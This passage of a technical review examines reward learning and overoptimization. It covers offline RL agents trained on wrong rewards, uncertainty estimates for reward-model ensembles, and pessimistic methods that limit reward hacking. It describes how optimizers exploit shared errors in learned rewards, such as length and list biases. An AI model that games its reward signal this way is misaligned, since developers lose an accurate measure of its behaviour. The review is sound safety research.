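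Yue and colleagues also trained a new agent on the finished reward in the real environment. It learned well, and more steadily than an agent given the true reward. In a similar test in Atari, some of the frozen reward models had failed badly. One likely reason for the better result here is that reward learning had lowered the reward for most behavior unlike the expert's. Such a reward can guide an agent back to the expert's path without containing much information about what the expert would want elsewhere.

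Pessimism keeps a policy away from the simulator's mistakes but doesn't correct them. Bhamidipaty and colleagues try to correct them by asking which of two simulated runs looks more physically realistic. They use the log-probability that the simulator gives each run as its Bradley–Terry score, so the answers train the dynamics instead of a reward. Learning the dynamics from scratch this way took about a million labels to do as well as learning from 1,000 recorded transitions. Correcting an existing simulator took far fewer labels. In 10-by-10 mazes, 1,600 labels aimed at uncertain states raised its accuracy from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when the queries started from states chosen uniformly. However, the labels came from a program with access to the true dynamics, and the maze test measured predictions rather than the behavior of a policy. The method also requires new judgments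 beyond a fixed record, and it doesn't correct errors in the reward.

### Agents trained on zero, random and negated rewards

A good score on a robot benchmark may depend little on the reward. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the true rewards in logged data with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. They trained about 16,000 agents, counting the runs used to choose settings, with five offline algorithms.

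The table gives results for ATAC, a pessimistic algorithm, on data from D4RL. A score of 0 corresponds to random behavior and 100 to an expert. Hopper is a one-legged robot. "Medium" data come from a mediocre policy, "medium-replay" data from many different policies, and "medium-expert" data from a mediocre policy and an expert.

| Data | Average in the data | Imitation | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
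|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker2d, medium | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 14.8 | 19.3 | 85.7 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 42.3 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 88.1 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

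Hopper's true reward gives points for staying upright and moving forward, with a small penalty for effort. The negated reward penalizes both, yet the agent trained on it with medium data stayed up for an average of 998 out of a possible 1,000 steps. The robots in the data lasted 457 steps on average, and the agent trained on the true reward lasted 808.

Wrong rewards did not always work. Policies trained on them did worse than policies trained on the true reward on the varied medium-replay data for Hopper and Walker2d, and on HalfCheetah they usually did no better than imitation. The results also depended on the algorithm. CQL, another widely used conservative method, scored 81.4 on Walker2d's medium data with the true reward and 2.0 when every reward was set to zero.

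Li and colleagues also tested 15 robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark. Each dataset held 110 attempts by a scripted controller, 100 of them with added noise. On new versions of a peg-insertion task, ATAC succeeded 82% of the time with the true reward, 88% with a reward of zero and 92% with the negated reward, while imitation succeeded 58% of the time. In picking an object from a bin, imitation succeeded 72% of the time, while ATAC succeeded only 41% of the time with the true reward and 37% with the negated one.

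Li and colleagues used the true reward to choose the settings that control pessimism in four of the five algorithms. For each dataset and each wrong reward, they picked the settings that gave the best true performance, then trained the reported agents with new random seeds. A developer who had only a wrong reward couldn't choose the settings this way. The fifth algorithm, Decision Transformer, wasn't tuned this way and scored between 62 and 64 on Hopper's medium data with all four rewards, but it doesn't explicitly maximize reward.

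### Why a wrong reward can be enough

Li and colleagues' explanation is that pessimism gives an agent a "survival instinct", a reason to stay within the recorded situations over the long term, and that the data often favor good behavior.

Suppose a negated reward subtracts one point for every step that a hopper stays upright, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. Staying upright forever then has a total discounted reward of −100. If the data contain no falls and the algorithm assigns a value of −200 to anything outside the data, falling has a lower value than standing. If the data instead included falls that ended the episode with no further reward or penalty, the same agent would fall as soon as it could.

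Li and colleagues removed the final transitions, in which the robots fall, from the Hopper and Walker2d data before training on wrong rewards. Without these transitions, a fall takes the robot into states the data doesn't cover. Removing them had little effect on most of ATAC's scores with the true reward, so it doesn't by itself make the algorithm perform well. But it means the researchers' knowledge that falling is bad shaped the data that the wrong-reward agents learned from.

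An agent that stays inside the data behaves well only if the data are suitable. In Hopper and Walker2d, a fall ends the episode, so the longest episodes tend to show the best walking. HalfCheetah has no such rule, and all its episodes last 1,000 steps. Its medium-expert data contain episodes with scores from 0 to nearly 100, and an agent can stay inside the data by copying the bad ones. The agent trained with the negated reward scored 41.0, almost the same as the average score in the mediocre policy's data alone.

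In Meta-World, Li and colleagues ended each episode when the robot succeeded and treated success as a state it could stay in forever. Failed attempts stopped after 500 steps. In the original version, successes and failures both last 500 steps, and they say that data from that version would not generally favor success.

Their theorem covers both parts of the explanation. A sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately maximizes the reward it is given among policies that stay inside the data. If every policy that does so is also good by the true reward, the agent will be good whichever reward in the class considered it was given. The theorem assumes that the data cover the best policy, and it does not account for the practical difficulty of finding a policy that stays inside the data.

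The same reasoning suggests that one could train a safe agent simply by deleting every unsafe step from the log. Li and colleagues tried this on 16 simulated navigation and manipulation tasks. With costs rounded to two decimal places, ATAC stayed within the safety limit on nine tasks, but on the four circling tasks it incurred between 2.8 and 6 times the permitted cost.

### Values supplied by the selection of data

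Good behavior after offline training therefore doesn't show that an agent has learned what people value. The behavior may instead come from people's decisions about which demonstrators to record, when to stop an episode and which steps to delete. Those decisions are also human judgments, and using them is sensible, but they affect the agent only by limiting what the data covers. They can't guide an optimizer once it leaves the data, whereas a correct reward still could.

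Li and colleagues suggest training the same algorithm on wrong rewards as a control. To measure how much the data help, they divide the best achievable score by the gap between that score and the worst result from three wrong rewards. With 100 as the best score, ATAC's ratio is about 12 on Hopper's medium data and 1.7 on HalfCheetah's medium-expert data, which means the worst result from a wrong reward is about 92 on the Hopper data but only about 41 on the HalfCheetah data. The HalfCheetah data are therefore a much more meaningful test of a learned reward.

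Yue and colleagues used samples from the same collection, and their main comparison has no control that keeps the same pessimism but sets the reward to zero. Imitation and the simpler method did poorly, so those samples didn't make every algorithm succeed, but the comparison doesn't measure how much of the successful method's performance came from the reward it learned.

Li and colleagues warn that if a log contains a social bias, relabeling it with a different reward may not easily remove the bias from the agent's behavior. For example, if a hospital's records show doctors giving one group of patients too little pain relief, a pessimistic agent may also undertreat that group, even with a reward that treats everyone's pain equally, because the log contains few examples of better treatment.

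### Optimal data and diverse data

Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that can't experiment but whose developers can ask people for comparisons. Their bound on a policy's loss is the sum of a term for errors in the dynamics and a term for errors in the reward. If the dynamics errors contribute ε_T and the developer will accept a total loss of ε, the number of comparisons needed is proportional to 1/(ε − ε_T)². With an acceptable loss of 20 points, the developer needs four times as many comparisons when dynamics errors contribute 15 points as when they contribute 10, and a hundred times as many when they contribute 19.

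One way of choosing questions is to ask about pairs of recorded trajectories. Another is to ask about pairs simulated with the learned dynamics, using policies that might be the best. In a simulation of sepsis treatment, the better version of the first approach needed an average of 642 comparisons to get within 20 points of the target on a 100-point scale. The second approach needed 225, and a method that could interact with the real environment needed 75.

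Pace and colleagues then varied the quality of the demonstrator in a small test environment. Poor demonstrators required more comparisons, which is consistent with the coverage theorems. Nearly optimal demonstrators gave the best results, but a perfectly optimal one did worse. They attribute this to a lack of diversity, which makes it hard to learn a reward from preferences.

If a doctor always gives the right dose, both records in every pair show that dose. Any reward that depends only on the dose scores the two records equally, so the answers can't distinguish a reward that penalizes double doses from one that favors them. Simulated pairs don't solve the problem, because a simulator can't learn the effects of double doses from a log that contains none.

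Li and colleagues consider data that show only perfect behavior ideal, because an agent that stays within them behaves perfectly with any reward. A learned reward is least necessary with such data, but it is also hardest to learn, because people need varied behavior to compare. More variety also gives the agent more ways to behave without leaving the data, so mistakes in the reward matter more. On Hopper, moving from medium data to the more varied medium-replay data raised ATAC's score with the true reward from 84.8 to 101.5 and lowered its score with the negated reward from 91.5 to 48.1.

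### Beyond simulated locomotion

Simulated robots are unusually well suited to this kind of training. A program can detect a fall immediately, falling is nearly always bad, and the agent is tested in the same environment that produced the data. The length of a chatbot conversation is much harder to interpret, since a long one may mean that the user found it helpful or was still waiting for an answer. An agent that stays within the recorded conversations could reproduce either kind.

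The locomotion results show that staying inside the data doesn't have to mean mediocre performance. On Hopper's medium data, ATAC roughly doubled the average score. But that data already contained the movements needed for a much longer run, and in an open-ended task the record may not contain the best actions.

*From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ni, Jain and colleagues, 2026) argues that conservative training is incomplete for agents that will keep learning after deployment. According to the paper, such training limits improvement to roughly the quality of the recorded behavior, and even a carefully chosen dataset may lack good actions. Small errors can take an agent into states that the data never covered, and the environment may change. The paper proposes that offline training should leave some probability on uncertain actions, so that the agent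 can later explore them and correct its mistakes. This is a position paper rather than a report of new experiments, but a locomotion benchmark with a fixed environment would seldom reveal the gaps it describes.

Such exploration would not correct a reward learned from a fixed record, and it would give the agent more chances to find the reward's errors.

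## Whether uncertainty estimates show where the data stop constraining the reward

Pessimistic optimization requires knowing which rewards the data support. Zhu and colleagues' guarantee relies on known features, so researchers have to estimate the uncertainty more crudely for neural networks. If these estimates were reliable, an optimizer could stop wherever the uncertainty became too large.

### Missing data and divided raters

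Suppose 1,000 raters compare a funny summary with a serious one and split evenly. A reward model should predict 50%, and asking another 1,000 raters won't change that. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or disagreement in the judgments. Suppose the model also predicts 50% for a 150-word summary against a 5,000-word one, because the record contains nothing like the longer text. This uncertainty is epistemic, and a few dozen judgments would remove most of it. An optimizer can safely pick either summary in the first pair, but it has no basis for picking the 5,000-word text in the second.

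Training several models on the same record gives a way to separate the two. If model k predicts that raters will choose the first option with probability p_k, and p̄ is the average of these predictions, then

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p_k(1 − p_k) + variance of p_k

The left-hand side is the total uncertainty about one rater's choice. The first term on the right estimates the aleatoric part, and the second estimates the epistemic part. If four models all predict 50%, the total is 0.25 and all of it is aleatoric. If two predict 90% and two predict 10%, the total is still 0.25, but 0.16 of it is epistemic.

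Some ensembles measure disagreement among annotators rather than a lack of data. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes a set of reward functions in which the share that prefers an answer should match the share of annotators who prefer it. If annotators are evenly split on the funny summary, the functions should be too, however many people have judged it. An optimizer that avoided answers on which the functions disagree would therefore avoid controversial answers, even those that many people have judged.

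### Disagreement within an ensemble

The most common estimate of epistemic uncertainty is the standard deviation of the scores that K reward models give to an answer y:

u(y) = √(Σ(r_k(y) − r̄(y))² / (K − 1))

Here r_k is the score from model k, and r̄ is the average across models. A pessimistic optimizer maximizes r̄(y) − c × u(y), where c sets the strength of the uncertainty penalty. The record constrains every model, so their scores should agree on answers like those in the record and differ more on other answers.

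The models in an ensemble may differ in their random starting weights, their samples of the comparisons, or their pretraining. Versions that need less compute train several small final networks, or several adapters (small sets of added weights), on one shared language model. Monte Carlo dropout runs a single network several times, randomly switching off different units each time.

The scores also need a common zero, since otherwise two models that make the same prediction for every comparison could give scores ten points apart. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) prevent this in *Helping or Herding?* by penalizing the squared sum of the two scores in each training pair. *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of uncertainty methods, uses the same correction for its ensembles.

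### A posterior over rewards, and the lava example

Another approach is to consider every reward function that might explain the evidence, instead of training a few models. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies this to a reward that a designer wrote by hand. The paper treats the handwritten reward as evidence of what she wants in the environments she had in mind, not as a definition that holds everywhere.

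"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her training maps contain only dirt, grass and targets, and she forgets that the robot might encounter lava. A robot that optimizes her reward as written may drive straight through it.

Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum w·φ of features such as the number of steps on each terrain. The method gives each set of weights the probability

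P(w | Alice's reward) ∝ P(w) × e^(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the prior probability of the weights. φ̃ is the average feature count of the behavior that Alice's reward produces on the training maps, and β is how good a designer she is assumed to be. Z(w) sums the same exponential over every reward function she could have written. A set of weights therefore becomes more probable if her reward produces behavior that scores higher under those weights than the behavior the alternatives would have produced.

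If the maps contain no lava, no reward function can make a robot step on it, so the lava weight cancels out of the fraction and keeps its prior distribution. If the prior allows any weight from −10 to 10, Alice's reward rules out none of those values. The robot draws samples from the posterior and chooses the route with the best worst-case reward. If one sample has a lava weight near −10, each step on lava loses about 10 points under that sample, so the robot goes around the lava.

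This worked well in simulation, whether the robot had a feature for lava or only raw sensor readings. It worked less well when a classifier trained only on dirt, grass and targets labeled the terrain first, because it could mislabel lava as a target.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold for the same reason that it avoids lava. The prior must also include something close to the true reward. If the features were the color values of each square, a weighted sum of them probably couldn't express what Alice wants, so the posterior would be spread over the wrong reward functions. The method assumes that designers make random errors, and the paper leaves systematic errors to future work.

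### Bayesian approximations on the last layer

Nobody can compute an exact posterior over all the weights of a large language model. Researchers usually approximate one for the last layer or for an adapter. The network turns an answer into a list of numbers z, called an embedding, and the last layer computes the reward as a weighted sum θ·z. A Laplace approximation fits a bell curve around the best value of θ, which gives

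u(y) = √(zᵀH⁻¹z)

H = Σ w_i(z_i⁺ − z_i⁻)(z_i⁺ − z_i⁻)ᵀ + λI

The sum runs over the recorded comparisons, with z⁺ for the preferred answer and z⁻ for the rejected one. The weight w_i is larger for close decisions, and λ is the strength of the prior. The uncertainty is small along directions in which the compared answers often differed. Suppose one coordinate of the embedding measures legal jargon, λ is 1, and we leave out the weights, as *RewardUQ* does to save computation. If 9,999 recorded pairs differ by one unit of jargon and in nothing else, each unit adds 0.01 points of uncertainty, compared with 1 point if no pair differs in jargon.

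This calculation takes the embedding as given. If the network gives a 5,000-word text nearly the same embedding as a 150-word one, the formula gives them nearly the same uncertainty. Ensembles built on one frozen network have the same limitation. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten identically trained last layers on one Gemma-2B network disagreed about the same benchmark answers, which the researchers interpret as meaningful variation in the learned preferences. But each layer has only 2,048 trainable weights, and all ten use the same frozen features, so their disagreement reflects uncertainty about how to weight those features and can't show whether they are the right ones.

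### Distance from familiar answers

Unfamiliarity can also be measured without asking how the reward might vary. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, calculate how far an answer's embedding h points away from the average embedding μ of the reward model's training data:

distance = 1 − h·μ / (‖h‖ ‖μ‖)

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, use prediction error instead. They freeze a reward model and train a smaller network P to reproduce the output T of one of its internal layers on typical answers. The uncertainty is

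u(y) = ‖P(y) − T(y)‖²

The small network should be accurate on answers like those it trained on and inaccurate on others. In an older version of the idea, random network distillation, T is a fixed random network. Yu and colleagues found that this was much less effective on school mathematics problems, presumably because a random network's features are mostly unrelated to what the reward model responds to.

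An answer's familiarity doesn't establish whether it is correct. A valid proof by an unusual method will have a large prediction error, while a standard solution with one wrong digit may have a small one. Yu and colleagues sampled their training answers from the language model, as a stand-in for the data that the reward model learned from, but an answer can be typical of the language model and still unlike anything that people have judged.

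Reward models can even disagree more about answers that are closer to their training data. Sahoo and colleagues found this pattern when they compared three policies trained with different penalty strengths, using three reward models to measure disagreement. This is only weak evidence, because three policies are very few and parts of the paper's explanation conflict with its measurements.

### How well disagreement tracks error

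Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested ensembles of reward models. They used a gold reward model, trained on human comparisons of summaries, to label the ensemble's training data. Since they knew the exact probability behind each label, they could calculate the ensemble's error on every pair and compare it with the variance among its members' predictions.

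The rank correlation between variance and error was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42, where 1 would mean that variance ranked the pairs perfectly by error. The larger figure corresponds to only about 13% of the variation in error. Yet the reward models' overall predictions were well calibrated on human labels, meaning that summaries given a 70% chance of winning won about 70% of the time.

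Gleave and Irving also used the ensemble to choose which human comparisons to train on. At each step they took 16 pairs and picked the one on which the models disagreed most, until they had 4,096. If disagreement showed what the models had not yet learned, training on these comparisons should have worked better than training on a random selection, but it did not. The test covered only summaries, and they caution that random selection may be hard to beat there.

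Christiano and colleagues earlier found that a similar method helped in about three-quarters of their games and robot tasks. Their reward models learned from scratch. Gleave and Irving suspect that the models in their own ensemble were too similar because they all started from one pretrained language model.

Eisenstein and colleagues tested that suspicion by pretraining five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The largest reward models, at three billion parameters, were all close to 71% accurate on held-out comparisons of summaries. But two reward models from different pretraining runs gave their highest score to different answers, out of the same 16, more than half the time. Reward models from the same pretraining run agreed more often, and they scored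 each other's top-ranked answers too highly.

They then averaged five reward models and used the average to pick the best of several summaries. They compared the chosen summaries with the reference policy's using a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons.

| Reward used for selection | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% |
| Five with different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
| Five with different pretraining seeds | 90.0% |

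More varied models help, and changing the pretraining seed adds more variety than changing the fine-tuning seed. But simply averaging their scores usually worked about as well as also penalizing disagreement, which suggests most of the benefit came from averaging out individual errors.

### Calibration tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent tests mostly check whether stated probabilities match observed frequencies. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy. *WildReward* (2026), which trains reward models on everyday conversations with chatbots, adjusts the confidence scale on half of a standard benchmark and reports an error of just 2.76% on the other half.

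*RewardUQ* compares four methods of estimating a reward model's uncertainty: ensembles of small final networks, ensembles of adapters, dropout and a Bayesian last layer. On benchmark comparisons, all four had a calibration error below 0.1 in the models examined, and their confidence bounds were off by less than 0.01 on average. No method was consistently best. Starting from a network already trained as a reward model often mattered more than the choice of method. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

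The same comparison includes the confident false rate, which is more relevant to optimization. It is the share of answer pairs in which the model ranks the worse answer higher and the two confidence intervals don't overlap. However, the test used benchmark answers and excluded reinforcement learning by design, so the rate could be much higher among answers that an optimizer has selected.

Calibration can also fail on new kinds of problems. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) tests process reward models, which estimate the chance that a partly finished solution will reach the right answer. Without recalibration, the models consistently overestimated this chance. The paper's new method largely corrected the bias, but existing recalibration methods did poorly on recent competition problems unlike those used to adjust them. Mathematics is a favorable case because a program can check the final answer.

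A low average calibration error, like high held-out accuracy, can hide the errors that matter to an optimizer. Suppose that in one of every 1,000 comparisons, a reward model gives an answer a 99% chance of winning when the real chance is 10%. These mistakes add less than 0.1 percentage points to the average calibration error.

### Five reward models that all reward length

Suppose a developer trains five reward models on the earlier comparisons of 50- to 150-word summaries. All five learn to reward length, at 0.019, 0.0195, 0.020, 0.0205 and 0.021 points per word. Their scores are centered so that a 100-word summary gets zero.

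| Length | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 0 | 0 |
| 150 words | 1 | 0.04 |
| 5,000 words | 98 | 3.9 |

Disagreement among the five models grows with distance from the data, but their average score grows in the same proportion. Subtracting one standard deviation from the average, or even 20, leaves the 5,000-word text far ahead. Subtracting more than about 25 makes every departure from 100 words score worse, so the optimizer makes no improvement. No strength of penalty makes it stop at 150 words, because none of the five models accounts for the possibility that extra words stop helping.

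Eisenstein and colleagues found something similar when they ran reinforcement learning against five reward models with different pretraining seeds, and against the average of the five. Training against the average doubled the length of the summaries and of the longest passage copied from the original post. In the human comparisons, the preferred summaries were only slightly longer than the rejected ones.

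When a helpful assistant was trained against the average of five reward models, about half of its answers became lists. The same happened with three of the five models individually. Only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human comparisons were lists, so the comparisons gave little reason to favor lists. The models seem to have acquired the preference from something else they shared. All five had the same architecture and learned from samples of the same text.

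Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier evidence that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for close decisions but underestimate it far from the training data. Optimization can move answers into regions where every model in the ensemble makes the same extrapolation error. The researchers expect Monte Carlo dropout to have the same problem.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give formulas for the effect. Suppose J models have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation ρ between any two. Then

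variance of the average score's error = σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

expected disagreement = σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

where disagreement is the average squared distance from the ensemble's mean. The two always add up to σ². For five models with σ² = 1, they are:

| Correlation of errors | Error variance of the average | Disagreement | Equivalent number of independent models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5 |
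| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1.1 |

The more reward models make the same mistakes, the less accurate their average is and the more they agree. Afrin and Shihab tested four real reward models and found that together they were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. If the errors had equal variances and those of any added models were just as correlated, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only about 1.8 independent ones.

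That figure is uncertain because Afrin and Shihab measured errors against another learned judge. Random mistakes by that judge look like an error shared by the whole panel, which would make the panel seem less diverse than it is. Mistakes the judge shares with the panel would have the opposite effect.

Scores alone can't show whether the models share an error. If every model gives a text 98 points, the text may deserve 98, or it may deserve −94 and every model may overrate it by 192. The scores and the disagreement among the models are the same in both cases. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general, so finding a shared error takes outside evidence, such as a new human judgment, or an additional assumption about the errors.

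### What search does to an imperfect estimate

Subtracting an uncertainty estimate from a reward produces another fixed function for the optimizer to maximize. The optimizer will favor answers that the reward overrates and whose estimated uncertainty is too low, so an estimate that is rarely wrong on ordinary answers may often be wrong on the selected ones.

But an imperfect estimate can still be useful. Suppose one draft in 1,000 is so overrated that it would outscore every good draft, and an uncertainty penalty eliminates 99% of these bad drafts. That leaves one in 100,000. The table shows how often best-of-n would choose a bad draft.

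| Drafts searched | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6% | 0.02% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1% |
| 100,000 | Almost 100% | 63% |
| 1 million | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

With the penalty, the developer can search about 100 times as many drafts at the same risk, which would be a large benefit for a chatbot that picks from 16 drafts. In practice, Yu and colleagues' prediction-error penalty raised accuracy on school mathematics problems from 71.5% to 81.1% at best-of-512. A badly calibrated signal may also give developers useful warnings. In *ODP-Bench* (2025), image classifiers became poorly calibrated on unfamiliar microscope images, but the agreement between them still ranked their accuracy almost perfectly.

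Such a penalty helps much less when the optimizer can search without practical limit, because it can find the remaining failures. The uncertainty estimate must then leave few or no confident errors among the highest-scoring options the optimizer can reach. It must also mark at least one good option as safe, or the optimizer will have nothing worth choosing. Good calibration on average does not guarantee that an estimate meets either requirement.

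A developer could test for confident errors by optimizing against the penalized reward, collecting the highest-scoring answers and asking people to judge them. Passing at one level of optimization pressure doesn't guarantee passing at a higher one. The test also needs judgments from outside the record, possibly a great many. Afrin and Shihab derived a statistical bound on how much a search can exploit a panel's errors, then tried it on mathematics problems with checkable answers. With 80 pairs of answers, the bound was too loose to be informative, and they estimate that a useful one would need about 100,000 pairs. Their guarantees cover a search that learns from earlier scores only if the errors remain equally well behaved on the answers it tries later.

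## Experiments that penalize rewards the model is unsure of

Penalizing reward by an uncertainty estimate might stop true reward from falling even if the estimate is only loosely related to error. Researchers can test this by optimizing against the penalized reward and measuring the results. Most who have tried report that the penalty works within the range they tested, although one paper reports that more conservative training led to more reward hacking later.

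### The lowest of five scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated Gao, Schulman and Hilton's design with openly available models. A seven-billion-parameter gold model labeled pairs of answers to 46,000 instructions. The researchers trained five proxies, usually with 44 million parameters each, on these comparisons. The proxies differed only in the random starting weights of their last layer and the order of their training data. In a second version of the record, the researchers made a quarter of the labels wrong to imitate disagreement among human raters.

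They combined the five scores by taking the average, by taking the lowest, or by subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average. The following invented scores show how the choice matters:

| Answer | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Y | 2, 2, 2, 2, 9 | 3.4 | 2 | −0.5 |

One mistaken model is enough to make the average favor Y, while the other two rules favor X. Neither rule helps when all five models make the same mistake, as in the earlier example where they all rewarded length.

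Coste and colleagues ran best-of-n up to n = 12,500, a KL divergence of 8.4 nats. The gold score never fell when they used the lowest score or the variance penalty, even with noisy labels. When they used the average, it fell if the labels were noisy. With correct labels, the final gold scores were about 30% higher than those from single reward models, and with noisy labels they were about 75% higher, but these percentages depend on where zero falls on the gold model's scale.

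Reinforcement learning was a harder test, and after 3,000 steps without a KL penalty, both pessimistic rules had reduced overoptimization but not eliminated it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss of gold score. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which reduced the final score considerably. For their main comparison, however, Coste and colleagues gave each method the KL penalty that produced the best final gold score, and a developer with only a static record couldn't choose the penalty that way.

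The variance penalty kept the policy to answers on which the reward models agreed. With noisy labels, their disagreement grew about 2.5-fold when the policy was trained on their average score, but by only about 20% with the penalty. Some overoptimization remained when the variance penalty was used without a KL penalty, so part of it presumably came from answers that all five models overrated.

*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduced the rise and fall with a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model. It reports that three output heads on one shared network reduced overoptimization while using only slightly more computing resources than a single reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues, who studied ensembles at about the same time, were less optimistic. Even with ensembles, their models' summaries became too short when optimized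 for factual accuracy.

### Pessimism over a family of rewards

*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) applied pessimism to DPO. If each answer appears in only one comparison, DPO can always lower its loss by widening the gap in implied reward between winner and loser, so the gap tends to infinity. A stronger KL setting slows this down but doesn't prevent it.

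Their remedy is to fit a reward model first, then train the policy until the differences between its implied rewards match those of the reward model, which are finite. They call this distillation. To make it pessimistic, they replace the single reward model with a set and look for the policy whose smallest improvement over the reference policy is as large as possible:

maximize over π: minimum over i of [average r_i under π − average r_i under π_ref] − β × KL

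In the summary example, the set might contain both the reward that rises with every word and the rival that falls after 150 words. Compared with a 100-word summary, a 5,000-word text gains 98 points under the first and loses 96 under the second. A 150-word summary gains 1 point under both, so the pessimistic policy writes 150 words. The method works here, unlike the five similar models, because someone included the rival reward in the set.

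Fisch and colleagues warn that the set can also be too large. If it contains a reward that penalizes every possible change, the policy stays almost identical to the reference policy. They recommend the smallest set that includes a reasonable approximation of the true reward, but it isn't possible to identify that set from the record alone.

They tested the method on Reddit summaries, using a reward model trained on human comparisons as the gold model. The gold model relabeled the data, and the longer summary won in 61% of pairs. They then selected training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. They built an ensemble of five reward models from subsets with different length biases, so that some favored long summaries and others short ones.

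When longer summaries were preferred in at most half of the training comparisons, every method that used distillation beat ordinary DPO and IPO, and the pessimistic ensemble generally did best. The policy tended to match reward models with the opposite length bias to its training set. When longer summaries were preferred more than 60% of the time, distillation from one reward model without added pessimism did best. The bias in the data then matched the gold model's bias toward longer summaries, so there was less to gain from guarding against it.

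Adding pessimism to DPO without distillation gave no benefit over the distillation methods. On a dataset of helpful answers with no added bias, the pessimistic ensemble won 65.8% of comparisons with the starting policy, distillation from one reward model won 65.6%, and DPO won 64.2%. Almost all of the ensemble's small gain over DPO therefore came from distillation.

The ensemble's success with biased data also depended on the researchers knowing that length was the misleading feature. When they instead built an ensemble from checkpoints from one reward model's training run, they saw no gain.

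### Training a reward model against its own top-scoring answers

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, build the pessimism into a single reward model. Their method requires no new human judgments and works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary reward model on the recorded comparisons.
2. For each prompt in a batch, draw 64 answers and keep the one that the current reward model scores highest.
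3. Adjust the reward model to lower that answer's score relative to an answer from the reference policy, while still predicting the recorded comparisons well.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the adjusted model.

The quantity to minimize is

average score of the best-of-64 answers − average score of the reference answers + β × prediction loss

The last term prevents the reward model from giving every selected answer a very low score. A larger β gives the record more weight, which reduces the pessimism.

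Among rewards that fit the record equally well, the method favors those that give the optimizer's choices low scores. In the summary example, it would favor the rival over the linear reward if a 5,000-word draft were among the 64 drafts. If one draft in 10,000 were that long, this would happen for about one prompt in 160. A trick that the base policy never produces would not appear in the drafts, so the reward model could still overrate it.

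Xu and colleagues tested the method on Reddit summaries with one-billion-parameter policies and reward models. A 32-billion-parameter language model compared the results with human-written summaries.

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

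The developer could therefore drop the KL penalty in this experiment. The policy moved very far from the reference policy without becoming bad, which is evidence against treating distance itself as harmful. But its win rate was only 0.6 points higher than that of a policy trained with an ordinary reward model and a KL penalty. In direct comparisons with six other policies, it won between 50.1% and 72.0% of the time.

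The supporting theorem doesn't apply to this result. It guarantees that best-of-n with the pessimistic reward does about as well as any best-of-n policy that the record covers, if the true reward is among the functions considered. Reinforcement learning without a penalty can produce policies outside that class.

The best-of-n results are also less informative about overoptimization than they look. With the ordinary reward model, the win rate rose from 28.4% at n = 16 to 34.2% at n = 128. With the pessimistic one, it varied between 36.6% and 39.2%. Pessimism improved the selected summaries, but the ordinary model's win rate had not begun to fall, so the results don't show whether pessimism would prevent a collapse.

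In another test, policies were trained to continue film reviews with positive sentiment. The pessimistic method scored 98.3, compared with 91.8 for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty and 95.0 for DPO. The same language model supplied both the training labels and the final scores, so the true reward was known exactly. But this reward measured only positivity, so it would not have dropped if the reviews had become less varied or stopped making sense.

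### Prediction error with 512 drafts

Yu and colleagues penalized an answer when a small network predicted its internal features badly. They trained that network on a three-billion-parameter model's answers to school mathematics problems, then used it on those problems and on two harder benchmarks, MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, which consists of reasoning tasks outside mathematics. Since each task has correct answers, the final score did not depend on a judge's opinion.

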